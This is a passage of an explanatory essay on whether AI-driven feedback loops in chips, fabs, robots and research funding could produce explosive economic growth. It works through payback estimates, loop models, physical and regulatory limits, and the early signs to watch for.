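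A narrow acceleration could still lead to a broad one. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of an AI that is trying to raise its benchmark scores and discovers how to learn a new task from very few examples. That discovery would help engineering far more than faster training code would. Filming a team of technicians would take years if an AI needed 10,000 hours of recordings to learn to install a chipmaking tool, but only two days if it needed ten hours.

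## Whether AI could build its own factories and laboratories

A robot that could learn to install a chipmaking tool in two days could help build a fab, which could then make chips for more robots. Most of the calculations so far leave out this possibility, keeping the supply of machines fixed while cognitive work becomes cheaper. If AI and robots can build more fabs, power stations and laboratories, a shortage of them delays progress but doesn't cap it, and the length of the delay depends on which of them is being built.

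| What grows | One turn of the loop | Time for one turn today |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | AI designs a better chip, an existing fab makes it, and AI runs on it | About 2 years |
| Chip manufacturing technology | AI helps to develop better transistors, and chipmakers build the capacity to make them | 5 to 7 years |
| Number of fabs | Earnings from AI chips pay for new fabs, which make more AI chips | 3 to 5 years |
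| Industry as a whole | Mines, power stations, factories and robots produce a second set of themselves | About 23 years, if output grows by 3 percent a year |

The first three times come from the schedules of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and of TSMC.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Computing power doubled about 20 times while investment doubled about four times, a ratio of almost five. Central estimates of this ratio for AI software are between one and two. The feedback loop for chips is therefore strong but slow, and it may have weakened because transistors have become much harder to shrink.

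80,000 Hours also reports that AI chip production doubles about every year, far faster than anyone can double the number of fabs. One way to increase production without building fabs is to switch existing ones from other products to AI chips. In the 2025 interview, Patel estimated that AI chips made up about 5 percent of the most advanced chip production. If every phone and computer maker gave up its share, AI chip output could rise twentyfold, or a little over four doublings. After that, it could grow only as fast as chipmakers add fabs or get more chips out of each wafer.

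### When two weak loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. The model has a technological loop, in which better technology speeds up research, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither would alone.

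Suppose each doubling of technology makes the next one twice as hard, but also lets automated researchers do 1.5 times as much work and makes the economy rich enough to pay for 1.5 times as much research. If only one of these two gains occurs, research effort rises 1.5-fold while the difficulty doubles, so each doubling takes a third longer than the last. If both occur, effort rises 2.25-fold, and each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last.

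| If the first doubling takes 12 months | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loop | 24 months | 16 years |
| Either loop alone | 16 months | 38 months |
| Both loops | 11 months | 7.5 months |

In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

The six-year date is less certain than the result about combining loops. Software research can respond to an improvement within weeks, but money spent on a fab takes years to produce chips, so the software loop may slow down until the chips arrive. The result also depends on AI taking over new tasks quickly enough to keep bottlenecks from slowing progress, which sceptics doubt.

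*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds data to the economic loop, since a growing economy generates more data for AI to train on. It also points out that the loop can run inside a single AI company, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing. This could speed up AI development long before AI affects national output much.

### Besiroglu's payback estimate

Besiroglu's estimate of the economic loop uses a $30,000 H100 chip. If the chip ran human-level software and earned a wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would earn back its price in four to seven months. An owner who spent all the earnings on more chips would double the number of chips in that time. Besiroglu gives a doubling time of about a year, which leaves some room for other costs.

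Hashrate Index, an industry site, puts the full cost at about $50,000 per chip, including the server, networking, storage and building. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* gives a similar figure. Electricity adds only about $1,000 a year per chip, if the chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting a large grid connection is a bigger problem than paying for the power.

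The wage is the weaker assumption. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If all those agents compete for the same jobs, customers will pay much less than a human wage. Something similar has already happened to chip owners. According to Latent Space, Nvidia projected that an H100 would rent for $4 an hour over four years, but prices fell far below that in under 18 months. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use earns about $17,500 a year. Hashrate Index reports that rents have since started rising again.

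| Assumptions | Time for a chip to earn its cost, before electricity |
|---|---|
| $30,000 chip, human wage | 4 to 7 months |
| $50,000 with building and equipment, human wage | 6 to 12 months |
| $50,000, half a human wage | 12 to 24 months |
| $50,000, rent of $2 an hour | 34 months |

The calculation also assumes that the owner can buy the next chip immediately. Suppose a chip earns its cost in a year, but the next chip has to come from a new fab and arrives three years after the owner pays for it. If all earnings go into new chips, the number of chips doubles about every two years. If a fifth of the chips also wear out each year, doubling takes two years and eight months.

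That is still growth of about 30 percent a year, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. A three-year wait for a fab slows the loop a great deal, but it doesn't by itself rule out very fast growth.

The estimate depends most on software being able to do a whole job. A program that does half of a lawyer's work makes the lawyer more productive, but it can't earn a lawyer's salary by itself. Without robots, even excellent software would eventually run out of profitable work. 80,000 Hours imagines a world in which everybody already has 100 PhDs checking every small decision, and another chip earns less than it costs.

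Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* models only the automation of mental work. It forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percent a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. This would be fast by historical standards, but not explosive.

### The industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" that might happen once robots can do the physical work too. A company that doubles the size of its factory today but keeps the same staff doesn't double its output. If it could also build robots to double its workforce, its output would roughly double. Robots could then use mines, factories and power stations to build more of them, without waiting for the human population to grow.

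The price of robots matters a lot. 80,000 Hours describes modelling by Epoch AI in which output grows by 30 percent a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to get cheaper with mass production, as solar panels did. Since 1976 the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by about 27 percent for each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, a $100,000 robot would reach $10,000 after production had expanded about 150-fold.

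Existing factories could provide some of that expansion. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car plants, which make about 90 million cars a year, might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. The range is wide, and car plants lack much of the equipment for making small precise gears and motors. The robots would also need chips from the same crowded fabs.

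MacAskill and Moorhouse think that industrial output could double every few years, or even every few months, judging by how fast companies already make factories and robots. They think the peak could be faster still, with doublings in days or weeks, because living things reproduce at that speed. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss three phases:

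1. AI directs human workers.
2. Robots and factories reproduce themselves without people.
3. Machines build products with atomic precision.

The biological comparison supports the fastest estimates only weakly. A fruit fly can produce another fly, including its brain, in a week or two, but it eats food that other organisms have made. Duckweed is a better example of how fast self-reproduction can physically be, since it can double in a few days from little more than sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. But duckweed can only make more of itself, and nobody knows how to make a fab or a steel mill in a similar way. The estimates of months or years for the second phase are more relevant to current engineering.

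Growth can't accelerate forever. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that acceleration would probably end when the time for one turn of the loop can't get any shorter. If that minimum were a year, industry would keep doubling every year, which is extremely fast but still finite.

Robots could expand laboratories in the same way. More laboratory capacity would help with the growing backlog of untested hypotheses, though it wouldn't shorten a 52-week treatment.

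### Erdil's case for broad automation

Erdil thinks rapid growth is more likely to come from this kind of expansion than from software alone. He accepts the sceptics' point about bottlenecks and would address them by increasing all the inputs together.

He told Patel that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital, such as machines and buildings, raises it by about 0.3 percent. If those figures held for large changes, ten times the labour would raise output about fourfold and ten times the capital about twofold. Both together would raise it eightfold, before counting any improvement in technology. China at times grew by more than 10 percent a year by accumulating capital and adopting new technology without a huge increase in its workforce, whereas AI could greatly increase the workforce as well.

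Patel asked why AI would need the whole economy when it could build a city of robot factories, like the Chinese manufacturing centre Shenzhen, in a desert. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only explosion, but he doubted that a single city would be big enough. The chip industry uses materials and components from all over the world, and AI developers rely on data that people have put on the internet over about thirty years. A separate AI economy would have to reproduce all of that, so it would be cheaper to trade with the existing one.

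Deployment also produces knowledge. Besiroglu pointed out that nobody twenty years earlier had a plan for the solar panels of 2025. Manufacturers discovered many of the improvements while they expanded production and suppliers improved the materials. An AI that only reasoned about solar panels in a data centre would miss much of this knowledge.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, applies the argument to research. A researcher's job involves much more than reasoning, including acting independently and keeping track of a long project. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, and those jobs make up far more of the economy than research does.

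On this view, progress can be very fast even if it depends on many separate skills and physical resources. Sceptics still need to explain why AI and robots can't expand those resources too.

Erdil's argument applies fully only once AI can replace workers flexibly, and he expected that to happen for remote work in about 2045. So sceptics could be right about the next ten years but not the ten after that. 80,000 Hours describes a group of forecasters, mostly economists, who expect chips and robots to matter more than algorithms and growth to accelerate gradually over 5 to 20 years.

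### What could stop the expansion

Production can keep growing only if robots take over every essential step or people can keep up with the rest. Suppose robots do 95 percent of the work of making robots, factories and power stations, and people must do the other 5 percent. The same number of people can then support 20 times as much production. If production doubles every year, it reaches that limit in a little over four years. If robots do 99 percent of the work, the limit is 100 times as much production, which takes just under seven years to reach.

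The last few percent might consist of polishing mirrors for EUV machines or freeing a robot whose arm has jammed. The many-skills view matters most here, because one skill that robots can't learn could stop the whole loop. But a twentyfold expansion would still be enormous, and it would leave several years to work on the missing skill.

Energy and minerals allow a lot of growth, but fast growth would reach their limits sooner than one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people use about 0.01 percent as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth. They say that capturing all the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times today's supply. Ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so they would need roughly five times that area. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 100 times today's level in under seven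 years.

They also note that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and aluminium. But a deposit that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use would last only ten if use doubled every year. Extraction must also keep up with demand, and a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to open because it needs surveys, permits, roads and power. Over the first few doublings, the time needed to open mines seems to limit growth more than the amount of metal in the ground.

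People will have to build the first automated factories at human speed, with ordinary equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect a fairly gradual start, but such a start can still lead to very fast growth. Suppose the first doubling of a fully automated industrial base takes four years, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Five doublings would take about 13.5 years and increase output 32-fold, which is average growth of 29 percent a year.

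Governments could also refuse to allow this. Erdil called regulation the strongest objection to expecting explosive growth, and noted that the world has largely avoided human cloning. He thought it reasonable to give a 10 to 20 percent chance that global restrictions would prevent explosive growth. But he considered AI harder to stop than cloning, because it is worth far more money and matters more to national security.

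A refusal would have to be fairly widespread to work. If a country with 5 percent of world output doubled its economy every two years while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, it would outproduce everyone else combined in a little over nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states might grow fastest, since they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. But hardly any country could grow that fast without imports. As long as only ASML makes EUV machines, the Dutch government can slow down the chip loop in countries it has no other power over.

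### Early signs

The revenue loop inside AI companies seems to have started. 80,000 Hours reports that leading companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But investors have paid for much of this expansion, and the evidence would be stronger if the companies paid for all their new computing power out of earnings.

For chips, the sign to look for is shorter waits for ASML's machines while output is rising. The fast Taiwanese project took 20 months from design to completion. A fab finished in well under that time would suggest that AI or robots were speeding up construction itself.

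For industry as a whole, the most useful measure would be the hours of human work needed for each new robot, including its parts and repairs. If a robot maker doubled its output several times without hiring more people, and its suppliers did the same, the loop would be close to running by itself. One highly automated assembly plant would be much weaker evidence, because its suppliers might have hired thousands of people.

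Economic growth would be a late sign. Suppose AI and robots produce 1 percent of world output and double their production every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total growth would be only about 4 percent in the first year and would not pass 30 percent until the seventh. By then, AI and robots would be producing about half of world output.
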